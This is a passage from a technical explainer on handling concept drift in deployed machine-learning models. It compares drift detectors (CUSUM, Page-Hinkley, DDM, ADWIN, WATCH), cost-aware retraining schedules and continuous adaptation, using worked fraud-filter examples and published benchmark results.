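4. Restart everything if a fresh copy earns much more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. Something must have improved.
5. Restart everything, too, if rewards fall well short of the optimistic estimates. Something must have got worse.

Short copies detect large changes quickly, and long ones eventually detect small changes. Wei and Luo proved that, again ignoring logarithms, the regret grows no faster than the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, where L is the number of stable periods and Δ is the total amount of change. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if it knows L and Δ.

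In theory, detection has an advantage when changes are few. Wei and Luo note that, outside the simplest bandit problems, fixed restart periods, windows and discount rates had only achieved regret on the order of L^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L is the number of stable periods and T is the number of steps. With ten stable periods in a million steps, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for detection's √(LT).

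Those figures leave out constants and logarithms, and for MASTER they turn out to be decisive. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds of the two tests. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test statistic can exceed 1. But the threshold for the first test (step 4) is at least

54 × (log₂T + 1) × ln(T) / √T.

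For a run of 100,000 steps this is about 35. The test cannot fire, whatever happens to the rewards.

Gerogiannis and colleagues give 1.24 billion steps as the shortest run in which the thresholds can be reached. That figure comes from the first test; the second test's threshold is a third as high, and the same arithmetic shows it can be reached at about 80 million steps. Both figures assume the most favourable conditions, and for a bandit with two actions the researchers' estimate rises to 143 billion. They also show that MASTER's regret bound is larger than T for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. Since regret can never exceed T, the bound guarantees nothing for those runs.

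In simulations of bandits with five actions over 100,000 steps, run 4,000 times for each setting, MASTER raised no alarms, even in settings with thousands of changes. Its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random with 5% probability at each step. A standard change detector combined with an ordinary bandit algorithm did much better. With ten changes per run, it raised 8.3 alarms on average when the changes were fairly large, but only 1.2 when they were small. In nearly every setting with larger changes, it had less regret than random restarts tuned to the true rate of change.

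These simulations suit detectors because the rewards stay constant between changes. They are still good evidence against using MASTER as published. An operator could lower its thresholds, but the proof would no longer apply. More generally, a method with an optimal rate may never raise an alarm, so it makes sense to calculate its threshold for the planned run length before relying on it.

### Counting the cost of retraining

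So far the only price of a restart has been lost accuracy. In a company, retraining also takes computing time, data preparation, checks and staff. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add these costs to the cost of errors. They divide time into periods and choose the schedule that minimises

α × (number of retrainings) + the sum of the error rates in all periods.

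The ratio α is c/(eN), where c is the cost of one retraining, e is the cost of one error and N is the number of predictions per period. Retraining lowers the total cost if it reduces the sum of the error rates in later periods by more than α.

In this invented example, a shop handles a million payments a month, and retraining its fraud filter costs €30,000. An error costs €10 on average, so each 0.1% of payments the filter gets wrong in a month costs €10,000. Then α is 30,000/(10 × 1,000,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The shop expects the present filter to get 0.25% of payments wrong this month, 0.40% next month and 0.50% the month after. A new filter would get 0.20%, 0.25% and 0.30% wrong in its first three months.

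| Decision | Errors over three months | Cost of errors | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.15% | €115,000 | €0 | €115,000 |
| Retrain now | 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.75% | €75,000 | €30,000 | €105,000 |
| Retrain next month | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.70% | €70,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 |
| Retrain in two months | 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.85% | €85,000 | €30,000 | €115,000 |

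Retraining the filter now would be worthwhile, but waiting a month would be better. A rule based only on whether retraining is worthwhile today would therefore trigger it too early.

Nobody knows the future error rates, including those of models that don't exist yet, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from a grid of past models and test periods, much like the one a back-test produces. Their method fits a simple regression to the grid, using the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the recent shift in the average inputs. It then estimates a range of possible total costs for retraining and for waiting, and retrains if the 95th percentile is lower for retraining. In their experiments, seven past periods were enough to start with.

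They compared this method with drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier method that also accounts for costs. Their method had the lowest total cost, averaged over a range of α values, on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which records flight delays, a version of CARA had a slightly lower cost.

Their results on Australian electricity prices show why a drift detector alone isn't enough to decide when to retrain. Over eight periods, a model that was never retrained had an accuracy of about 65%. ADWIN, a common detector, triggered one retraining on average and raised accuracy to 70%. That reduces the summed error rates by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so the retraining is worthwhile only if α is below about 0.4. ADWIN doesn't take α into account, so it retrained just as often at α = 0.9 as at 0.1. At α = 0.9, its total cost was 3.27, compared with 2.78 for never retraining.

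At α = 0.9, where retraining was expensive, the forecasting method almost never retrained and nearly matched the best schedule chosen in hindsight. At α = 0.1, where retraining was cheap, it retrained too rarely. It retrained 2.5 times on average, for a cost of 2.24, while the best schedule retrained between five and six times, for a cost of 1.93.

Regol and colleagues also give a formula for the largest number of retrainings that could be worthwhile, T − √(α/L), where T is the number of periods and L is the largest difference in error between models trained one period apart. The formula can fail even with one period. If L = 0.2 and α = 0.1, retraining can save 0.2 at a cost of 0.1, but the formula wrongly rules it out by giving a maximum of 0.29 retrainings. Comparing schedules directly, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

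An operator may have only a rough idea of α, particularly if the cost of an error includes lost customers. In a test on game reviews, a moderately wrong value raised the forecasting method's total cost by less than 1%. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it, so an unsure operator is probably safer choosing a value at the low end.

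## Setting a drift detector and knowing what it will miss

In the worked example, restarting did better than continuous tracking only if the detector fired within about 90 steps of a jump and missed no more than about one jump in 70. Whether a real detector can meet both limits depends on its settings, the size of the change and the supply of labels. An operator can estimate most of this before deployment with simple arithmetic.

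### Adding up the errors

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Let eₜ be 1 if the model gets example t wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let e₀ be its normal error rate. After each label, the detector computes

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − e₀ − δ)

and raises an alarm when gₜ exceeds a threshold λ, which has nothing to do with the step size λ of earlier sections. The small allowance δ makes the sum fall on average while the error rate is normal, so chance runs of errors usually fade away. The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that replaces e₀ with the average of all errors so far, so the operator doesn't need to know the normal rate in advance.

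If the error rate rises by Δe, the sum grows by Δe − δ per example on average. Starting from zero, it reaches the threshold after about

λ/(Δe − δ)

labelled examples. Take λ = 50 and δ = 0.005. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the alarm takes 50/0.045, or about 1,100 examples. A rise to 40% takes 50/0.295, or about 170, and a rise to 11% takes 10,000. A rise to 10.4% is smaller than δ, so the sum keeps drifting down and only chance can set off the alarm.

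Lowering λ shortens the delay proportionally but increases false alarms by a much larger factor. With a normal error rate of 10% and independent errors, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 400,000 examples at λ = 50. Lowering λ to 25 halves the delay but makes false alarms about twenty times as frequent, or one in about 20,000 examples.

These settings would be useless for the fraud filter in the retraining example. Its error rate was expected to rise from 0.25% to 0.40% in a month, and that rise of 0.0015 is well below δ. A common rule is to set δ to about half the smallest rise worth catching. With δ = 0.0007 and λ = 20, the delay is 20/(0.0015 − 0.0007) = 25,000 payments, less than a day's traffic for a shop with a million payments a month. The same approximation puts false alarms about four years apart, but they would be more frequent because fraud comes in waves.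 After tuning, nearly all of the delay is the 30-day wait for labels.

Another weakness of the Page-Hinkley test is that its running average absorbs the new errors. Suppose again that the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. After 10,000 normal examples, the test needs about 1,200 more to raise an alarm, close to the formula. After only 1,000 normal examples, it needs about 2,500. After 500, the statistic peaks at about 35 on average and then declines, because the running average has risen close to 15%. The test may therefore never detect the failure of a model that fails soon after launch.

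### Comparing old and new error rates

*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM). DDM tracks the error rate p over the n examples since the last reset, along with its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min.

1. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start storing examples.
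2. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, declare drift and train a new model on the examples stored since the warning.
3. If the error falls back before then, treat the warning as a false alarm.

The warning level determines how far back the new training data goes when a model restarts from scratch. On an Australian electricity market dataset, a decision tree trained on the examples DDM selected got 10.4% of the last day's price movements wrong, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. Gama and colleagues also searched for the best starting point using the last day's actual price movements, and the best they found gave the same 10.4% error. On artificial data, detection cut a small neural network's final error from 35% to 0.2% on one task, but for a perceptron, a simple linear model, it made no difference or did slight harm on four of the eight tasks.

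DDM takes longer to detect drift the longer a model has been stable, because p is the average error rate over the whole period. If the error rate has held at 10% for 10,000 examples and then rises to 15%, DDM needs about 1,400 more examples to declare drift. After 100,000 stable examples, it needs about 4,000.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this by choosing how much of the past to keep. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window that grows while the data is stable and shrinks when it changes. After each example, ADWIN considers many ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ examples and a newer part of n₁. It drops the older part if the two average errors differ by more than

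√[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/q)],

where n = n₀ + n₁ and q is the permitted probability of a false alarm. With q = 0.002 and 10,000 stable examples behind it, a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 5,200 new examples to cross this bound, and a rise to 40% takes about 95. A tighter version of the bound that uses the variance of the errors brings the 5,200 down to about 2,000.

ADWIN's guarantee assumes independent values between 0 and 1. The parameter q limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, not over the whole run, so q = 0.002 would permit 2,000 false alarms over a million steps. The bound is conservative, so ADWIN usually raises far fewer.

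In *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) measured detection delays and false alarms on artificial streams of 100,000 examples, where they knew when each drift occurred. They mislabelled 10% of the examples to simulate noise. The table gives averages for a decision tree that grows as data arrives. One stream had four abrupt drifts, and the other had three gradual ones.

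| Detector | Abrupt: delay | Abrupt: missed | Abrupt: false alarms | Gradual: delay | Gradual: missed | Gradual: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 91 | 0 | 0.3 | 301 | 0 | 0 |
| Page-Hinkley | 230 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 560 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDM | 196 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 444 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| ADWIN | 65 | 0 | 4.8 | 521 | 0.6 | 475 |

The researchers counted an alarm raised more than 250 examples after an abrupt drift as both a missed drift and a false alarm. Page-Hinkley's figures for missed drifts and false alarms are identical, which suggests that most of its false alarms were late detections of real drifts.

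ADWIN was the fastest of the four detectors on the abrupt stream but raised a false alarm about every 210 examples on the gradual one. Each alarm restarted the tree, so it seldom had time to learn much, and its accuracy was 72%, compared with over 89% for the other three. Pesaranghader and colleagues suggest that a stricter setting might help.

Their own detector, which gives recent predictions more weight, had the shortest delay on the gradual stream, about 210 examples. However, they chose its window size to suit each type of drift and left the older detectors at their default settings. The abrupt drifts also reversed every correct answer, so the delays in the table for abrupt drift are close to the shortest an operator could expect.

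### Testing the inputs

A detector that needs no labels can respond on the day the inputs change. The usual method is a two-sample test, which compares a reference sample, such as last month's payments, with a recent one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single numerical feature.

1. For every value x, find the share of the reference sample at or below x and the share of the recent sample at or below x.
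2. Take the largest gap between the two shares, D.
3. Raise an alarm if D exceeds c√(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, c is 1.36.

Suppose 30% of last month's payments were under €20, compared with 38% of this week's. With 1,000 payments in each sample, the threshold is 0.061, so the gap of 0.08 triggers an alarm. With a million payments in each sample, the threshold is 0.002, so the test will flag a shift of 0.2 percentage points that makes no difference to the filter.

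The calculation never uses Y, so it can't detect a change confined to P(Y|X), however many payments the shop collects.

Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. Foreign cards and night-time purchases might each be as common as before but now occur together. An operator can look for such changes by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed.

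Bayram and colleagues describe hierarchical detectors, in which one test issues a warning and another confirms or rejects it. In the fraud filter, an input test could prompt investigators to label a sample of the unusual payments immediately, and the team could then use an error-based test on those labels to decide whether to retrain. This reduces the label delay, but only for drift that shows up in the inputs.

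### How many false alarms to expect

If a team tests 100 features every day at the 5% level, it should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts. If the features are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Testing each of 100 features at a threshold of 0.05/100 = 0.0005 keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, which still allows about 18 false alarms a year. Limiting them to one a year requires a threshold of 1/36,500, or about 0.00003, for each test.

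Stricter tests need more data to detect the same shift. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, c rises from 1.36 at the 5% level to 2.04 at the 0.0005 level and 2.37 at the 0.00003 level. The sample size needed is proportional to c², so a shift that is just detectable from one day's payments at the 5% level needs two and a quarter days' payments with the Bonferroni correction, and three days' at the level that limits false alarms to one a year. The added delay is modest, given that the stricter tests remove nearly all of the false alarms.

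Another option is to require an alarm from the same feature on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, this cuts the expected number of false alarms from five a day to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, but it delays detection by at least one day.

None of these corrections prevents alarms about real but harmless shifts. Most of the shifts in Dasari's 190 features were real, and a stricter test would still detect many of them given enough data.

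Repeatedly testing the same growing sample causes a similar problem. An ordinary test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on a sample of fixed size. Someone who reruns the test after every new label and stops at the first significant result has many more chances of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound intended to fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but the share of failed runs soon passed 10% when they checked it continuously.

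They also tried dividing the permitted error among successive looks. If each look gets half as much as the one before, the twentieth gets only about one in ten million. Making the share inversely proportional to the square of the look's number leaves the twentieth about 1.5 in ten thousand, but this still made the bound less sensitive than it needed to be. Consecutive looks share most of their data, so treating each as a new opportunity for error overcorrects.

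### A test for harmful change only

Podkopaev and Ramdas's alternative deals with both problems. It monitors the model's risk (its expected loss) and raises an alarm only if the risk rises by more than the operator has chosen to tolerate.

1. Choose a loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. From labelled examples set aside before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the model's original risk.
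3. As labels arrive in use, keep updating a lower bound on its current risk. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however long the series runs.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds the upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerance.

If the risk hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, the detector can raise an alarm only if one of its two bounds is wrong. If each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every label for years.

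This guarantee requires a bounded loss, so it would not cover financial losses with no upper limit. It also requires independent examples with correct labels, although the labels can arrive late. Some versions of the lower bound require the average loss on current data to stay constant, while others allow it to drift. The labelled examples must also represent the traffic whose risk the operator wants to measure. If a fraud filter gets labels mainly for suspicious payments, the measured risk would mainly reflect those payments.

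In tests on handwritten digits with several kinds of image distortion, only shifting the digits in a random direction consistently triggered the detector. This distortion looks like the mildest to a person, but it reduced the network's accuracy the most. An input test would probably have flagged the harmless distortions as well.

One of the test's two blind spots is a harmful rise in error that only slightly exceeds the operator's tolerance. In one of the simulations, with 1,000 examples set aside, the upper bound on the original error was about 2.5 points above the measured value. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test would raise an alarm only if the lower bound exceeded that measured value by about 7.5 points, so it may never detect a rise of 6 points. Setting aside more examples brings the upper bound closer to the measured value.

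The version that allows drift has the other blind spot, because it monitors the average risk since deployment and earlier low-error examples dilute a later rise. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 100,000 examples and 20% from then on, the average doesn't reach 17.5% until another 300,000 examples have arrived. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm by the average since the start, so the same dilution applies.

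Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every example and an alarm is raised as soon as any test raises one. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of a, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/a examples. Setting a to 1% guarantees an average of only 100 examples, and guaranteeing 20,000 requires setting a to 0.005%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related method varies inversely with the rise in risk, much as in the CUSUM formula.

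### Allowing for shifts the model can handle

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, based on betting. Its monitor keeps a calibration set of labelled examples and scores each new example by how far the prediction was from the correct answer. The new example's conformal p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as large as its own score. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After harmful drift, small p-values become more common.

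A conformal test martingale is the running stake of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new p-value. A bet on small p-values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. This averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they are when nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to gain. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and thirteen of them in a row turn 1 unit into more than 100. If there is no drift, an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

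The standard martingale assumes that the data is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Even a harmless shift violates this assumption. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that standard martingales followed similar paths under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, and that the evidence of drift can fade as the new data becomes normal.

WATCH adds weights to handle shifts in the inputs. When a separate monitor detects a change in P(X), a classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its output is used to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. WATCH then gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. If the estimate is right and P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the p-values stay evenly spread and no alarm follows. An alarm therefore means that either P(Y|X) has changed or the inputs have shifted too far for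 reweighting to work. Prinster and colleagues diagnose a change in P(Y|X) if the input monitor hasn't detected a shift, and an extreme input shift if both monitors have raised alarms. The second diagnosis could be wrong if the inputs and P(Y|X) change together, as they might with a new kind of fraud.

The 1% limit holds only if the estimated weights are exactly right, which they never quite are. It also requires bag sufficiency, which means that once the past examples are known, their order adds no information about the next one. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap, and a counterexample with three observations, after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory while preparing the fifth version. The condition holds automatically for the input shifts that WATCH is designed to handle, so their experimental results remain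 valid.

One test of WATCH used medical survey data and introduced a harmless input shift after 500 examples. The standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. Further tests on three datasets measured the average delay in detecting harmful changes in P(Y|X). In these tests, WATCH used an input monitor and weights, and was compared mainly with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods.

| Guarantee and method | Medical survey | Bicycle hire | Superconductors |
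|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm: WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Same guarantee: Podkopaev and Ramdas | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| At least 20,000 examples to a false alarm on average: WATCH | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Same guarantee: Podkopaev and Ramdas | 111 | 154 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict guarantee, but under the weaker one it was clearly faster on only one dataset. Dilution may explain much of the difference, since the restarted tests don't have to overcome a long average of good results. The choice of guarantee matters more than the choice between the two methods for an operator who can accept an occasional false alarm.

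WATCH also doesn't measure harm directly. It can treat an excess of large p-values as evidence of a shift, as well as an excess of small ones, so a change in P(Y|X) that made the predictions more accurate could raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method is better for an operator with a specific limit in mind, such as a five-point loss of accuracy.

### When a detector never fires

Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, reported that standard detectors almost entirely failed on a forecasting task. They trained a neural network to predict processor, memory, disk and network use in Alibaba's data centres. They introduced artificial drift into two datasets, one of machines and one of containers (isolated software environments that share machines). In the sudden version, they multiplied the data by 1.5 halfway through a 301-step test. Each alarm triggered one small update of the model,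 not a reset. The table shows the average error under sudden drift, with the number of updates in brackets.

| Trigger for an update | Machines | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 (0) | 0.129 (0) |
| ADWIN | 0.178 (0) | 0.129 (0) |
| DDM | 0.178 (0) | 0.129 (0) |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.177 (1) | 0.072 (5) |
| Every 8 steps | 0.168 (37) | 0.038 (37) |
| Every 5 steps | 0.167 (60) | 0.035 (60) |
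| The researchers' own detector | 0.167 (42) | 0.026 (about 31) |
| Every step | 0.164 (300) | 0.018 (300) |

ADWIN and DDM never fired under any of the four kinds of drift tested on either dataset. Contrary to the abstract, Page-Hinkley did fire, once in each test on the machine dataset and up to five times on the container dataset, where it cut the error under sudden drift by 44%. The fixed schedules reduced the error in every test.

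The results for the machines are consistent with this arithmetic. Judging by the averages, the drift raised the error by about 0.025. Page-Hinkley ran with λ = 2 and δ = 0.005, so its expected delay was 2/(0.025 − 0.005), or 100 steps, and only about 150 steps remained after the drift began. ADWIN ran on errors rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where the rise was about 0.08. With 150 steps on each side of the change, its original bound requires a difference of about 0.26, so it had almost no chance of firing on a stream that short.

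The container results are harder to explain, because the error rose about sevenfold and ADWIN still didn't fire. The rescaling may explain this, since it capped all errors at twice a reference level. The researchers' own detector, which fires when the recent average error exceeds that reference level, also produced results that are odd for a single fixed threshold. It never fired on the original container data, where the average error was 0.031, but it fired about 60 times under recurring drift, where the average error was 0.015.

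The study is weak evidence that ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley are unsuitable for numerical forecasts in general, because it tested them only on artificial drift, with one group's settings, over 301 steps. The setup also favoured frequent triggers. Each update was small and almost always helped, so a false alarm did little harm beyond using computing time. Full resets on a fixed schedule might have done much worse. The problem with thresholds should carry over to other systems, since a threshold suited to one scale of error, or to a stream of 100,000 examples, can be unreachable with errors on another scale or in a much shorter stream.

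An operator can test a drift detector by replaying it on the stored errors from a back-test. Alarms during periods known to be stable give the false-alarm rate. To measure the detection delay and the share of misses, the operator can add an artificial rise in the errors, of the smallest size that matters, at many starting points. The model has to stay fixed during the replay, because one that keeps learning may bring its errors down before the detector's statistic reaches the alarm threshold.

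## Comparing the strategies when correct answers arrive

Replaying stored errors tests only the detector, so researchers usually compare whole strategies by running each one through the same labelled stream, a procedure called prequential evaluation.

1. Give the model the next input and record its prediction.
2. Reveal the label and score the prediction.
3. Let the strategy use the label to adjust the model, update a detector or add to its stored data.
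4. Go on to the next input.

A strategy's accuracy is its average score. Each model is tested on an example before learning from it, so memorised answers don't raise its score. The usual version of this test reveals each label before the next prediction, which lets a strategy score well without learning anything about the inputs. A realistic test of the fraud filter would hold each label back for about 30 days.

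### When repeated labels make resets look good

When correct answers arrive, the simplest strategy is to predict that the next label will be the same as the last one. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) reports that this rule scores 84.8% on the Australian electricity data and 91.4% on CoverType, a dataset of forest types. Always predicting the most common label scores about 57% on both. None of the 21 other methods in the paper beat the last-label rule on CoverType.

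Resets can also benefit from the same repetition. Suppose half of all labels are "up" and half "down", the inputs are useless, and each label has an 85% chance of repeating the previous one. These probabilities never change, so there is no drift. A model that learns the overall frequencies is right half the time, but one that remembers only the latest example is right 85% of the time. Frequent alarms would therefore improve accuracy even if they were random, because each one discards what the model learned from older examples.

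Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, showed that a "non-change detector" can raise a classifier's accuracy for this reason, and concluded that researchers shouldn't judge detectors by classifier accuracy alone. Pesaranghader and colleagues included blind resets in their tests on real data. The table shows their results for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as independent evidence.

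| When the model resets | Electricity: resets | Electricity: accuracy | CoverType: resets | CoverType: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.4% | 0 | 60.5% |
| When ADWIN fires | 88 | 81.0% | 1,151 | 83.2% |
| When DDM fires | 143 | 81.2% | 4,634 | 88.0% |
| Every 100 examples | 453 | 84.8% | 5,810 | 87.7% |

Blind resets beat both detectors on the electricity data, but only matched the last-label rule. When Pesaranghader and colleagues made their detector less strict, its alarms on this dataset rose from 126 to 265 and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.6%. Nobody knows when drift occurs in either dataset, so we can't tell how many of the extra alarms were false. Read and Žliobaitė add that CoverType has no natural order in time. Its runs of identical labels come from how somebody arranged the examples.

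Cohen's kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, doesn't solve the problem, because the last-label rule still scores 0.69 on the electricity data, compared with 0.63 for Naive Bayes with ADWIN. A better check is to compare the detector with the last-label rule and with the same number of resets at regular or random times. If the previous label is available when the model is deployed, the operator can add it to the model's features and benefit from it without resets. In the fraud filter it isn't available, so an advantage that depends on it would disappear.

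### The case for continuous adaptation

Much of the research on data streams assumes that examples are drawn independently and that their distribution occasionally changes. Read argued in 2018 that these assumptions contradict each other. Let C be 0 before a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and 1 after it. If successive steps were independent, C at one step would give no information about C at the next, but once C is 1 it stays 1. The model never observes C, but past inputs and labels carry information about its current value. A drifting stream is therefore a kind of time series, and Read proposed tracking the relation as it changes instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

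The argument supports detectors as much as tracking, since a detector also uses past errors to test whether the relation has changed. Dependence over time also doesn't make drift predictable. If a fraud gang adopts a new trick on 1 March, the change will show up in the labels for March, but there may be no sign of it in February's.

Read's second argument concerns what a reset does to the error. A model's expected squared error has three parts:

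noise + variance + bias².

No model can predict the noise. Variance measures how much the model would differ if it had learned from another sample, and bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. After a change, the old model's bias includes the difference between the old relation and the new one. A reset removes this bias but increases the variance, because the new model has seen few examples. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many models, brings the variance back down. Read described a vicious circle under long, intense drift, in which more detection leads to more resets, which encourage larger ensembles that need more computation.

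A reset also discards anything the model learned that is still true. Continuous updating by gradient descent starts from the old parameters, so it can keep the part of the old relation that hasn't changed. Read accepted that a detector is best suited to an abrupt change if the old and new tasks are unrelated, but thought such a complete change unlikely in practice.

That concession is probably too narrow. In the earlier tracking calculation, restarting a small model beat tracking after a jump no larger than the noise in a single reading. Restarting can be better even when only some things have changed, as long as the model can easily relearn what hasn't.

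### Gradient descent against 100 resetting trees

Read tested the argument by comparing a single linear model trained by gradient descent with an adaptive random forest of 100 decision trees. These were Hoeffding trees, which add a branch only after enough examples have arrived to make it nearly certain that the branch helps. ADWIN monitored the forest and triggered the replacement of trees. The linear model's inputs included products of up to three features, so it could represent curved boundaries, and its step size didn't shrink over time. A third method stored past examples and predicted from the most similar ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

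| Dataset | Gradient descent | 100 resetting trees | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.9 | 86.2 | 79.8 |
| Random tree data | 81.8 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| CoverType | 92.6 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Artificial stream with steady drift | 95.1 | 93.6 | 96.0 |

The forest did slightly better on the two real datasets, and gradient descent did better on the two artificial ones. The difference in running time was clearer, with the forest sometimes taking ten times as long or more. The gradient-descent model was faster even though multiplying features together takes a lot of computation, since a full expansion turns CoverType's 54 features into about 29,000. Read timed only the first 10,000 examples of each stream and noted that faster implementations of the trees exist.

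The forest's difficulty comes partly from how slowly its trees grow, because a tree that is reset loses accuracy until it regrows. On an artificial stream without drift, a single Hoeffding tree made its first split only after about 7,000 examples, when its accuracy jumped by 10 points.

The test shows that a fairly simple tracker can perform about as well as a much larger ensemble. It doesn't isolate the value of tracking, because the methods differed in the kind of model they used as well as in how they responded to drift. The artificial stream with steady drift also has a straight boundary that rotates at a constant rate, which suits gradient descent particularly well. On the electricity data, both methods beat the last-label rule by less than 1.5 points.

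Read's later advice, in a survey written with Žliobaitė, is more cautious. The two recommend incremental adaptation when drift is almost constant, and resets when abrupt changes are common or the operator has no idea what to expect. They consider resets wasteful but robust, because a reset prevents what they call catastrophic remembering, in which a model can't discard an old relation. Adaptive models need closer monitoring and tuning, particularly of the step size, and may take longer to recover from a drastic change.

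A mature model may not need frequent updates. The first example of a new relation is all the evidence the model has about it, but the thousandth is only a thousandth of the evidence. Once a model is well established and the data is stable, updating it in occasional batches loses little.

### The choice of window and the drift it shows

Any strategy that forgets old examples needs a rule for which examples count as recent. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that this choice affects what drift an operator sees. In their example, readings have a standard deviation of 1, and their true average rises in increments from 0 to 10 over a window of 100 time steps. A detector has to split this window into an older and a newer part.

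If the detector cuts at the midpoint, the older readings average about 2 and the newer ones about 7. If it cuts at step 90, the newer readings average about 9, close to the current value, but the older ones average about 4, far from the starting value. Every cut between steps gives a difference of about 5, half the real change. For an abrupt change, the comparison is accurate only if the cut falls close to the moment of change, and the detector isn't given that moment.

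The length of the window also affects whether a detector finds drift. A shop that compares Sunday's payments with Friday's may see drift that disappears when it compares this week with last week. Continuous adaptation has the same problem, because the step size determines how quickly old examples lose their influence. The problem is a reason to test several settings, but it doesn't favour either strategy.

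Gower-Winter and colleagues argue, second, that alarms on real data can rarely be verified because nobody has a list of the true drifts. Researchers therefore tend to cite improved accuracy as evidence that a detector works, which they call the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A good detector may raise accuracy, but so may any rule that retrains the model more often on recent data. An alarm also gives only a time, without showing what has changed or whether it matters.

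The conclusion that drift detection is ill-posed seems right for the general question of whether the distribution has changed, but too strong for narrower questions. For example, an engineer can often confirm that a new payment page caused a shift. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas checks only whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount, which labelled examples can settle.

### What happened on 11 streams

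Gower-Winter and colleagues ran 22 methods on 11 real or partly artificial data streams, with default settings and labels that arrived immediately. Forests of decision trees performed best.

- The adaptive random forest replaces individual trees when detectors fire.
- The Mondrian forest learns from every example and has no detector.
- Two ordinary forests retrain at fixed intervals, one on the latest batch alone and the other on all data so far.
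- A static forest trains once, on the first 100 examples.

The ordinary forests were retrained every 50 examples on most streams, every 500 on the insect data and every 5,000 on CoverType. The table gives each forest's median rank (1 is best) across the 11 streams and its accuracy in per cent on four of them.

| Forest | Median rank | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Insects, incremental drift | Yoga |
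|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, with detectors | 2 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 58.7 | 68.8 |
| Mondrian, no detector | 3 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| Retrained on all data | 3 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 79.0 |
| Retrained on the latest batch | 4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Never updated | 14 | 62.6 | 55.8 | 19.3 | 60.0 |

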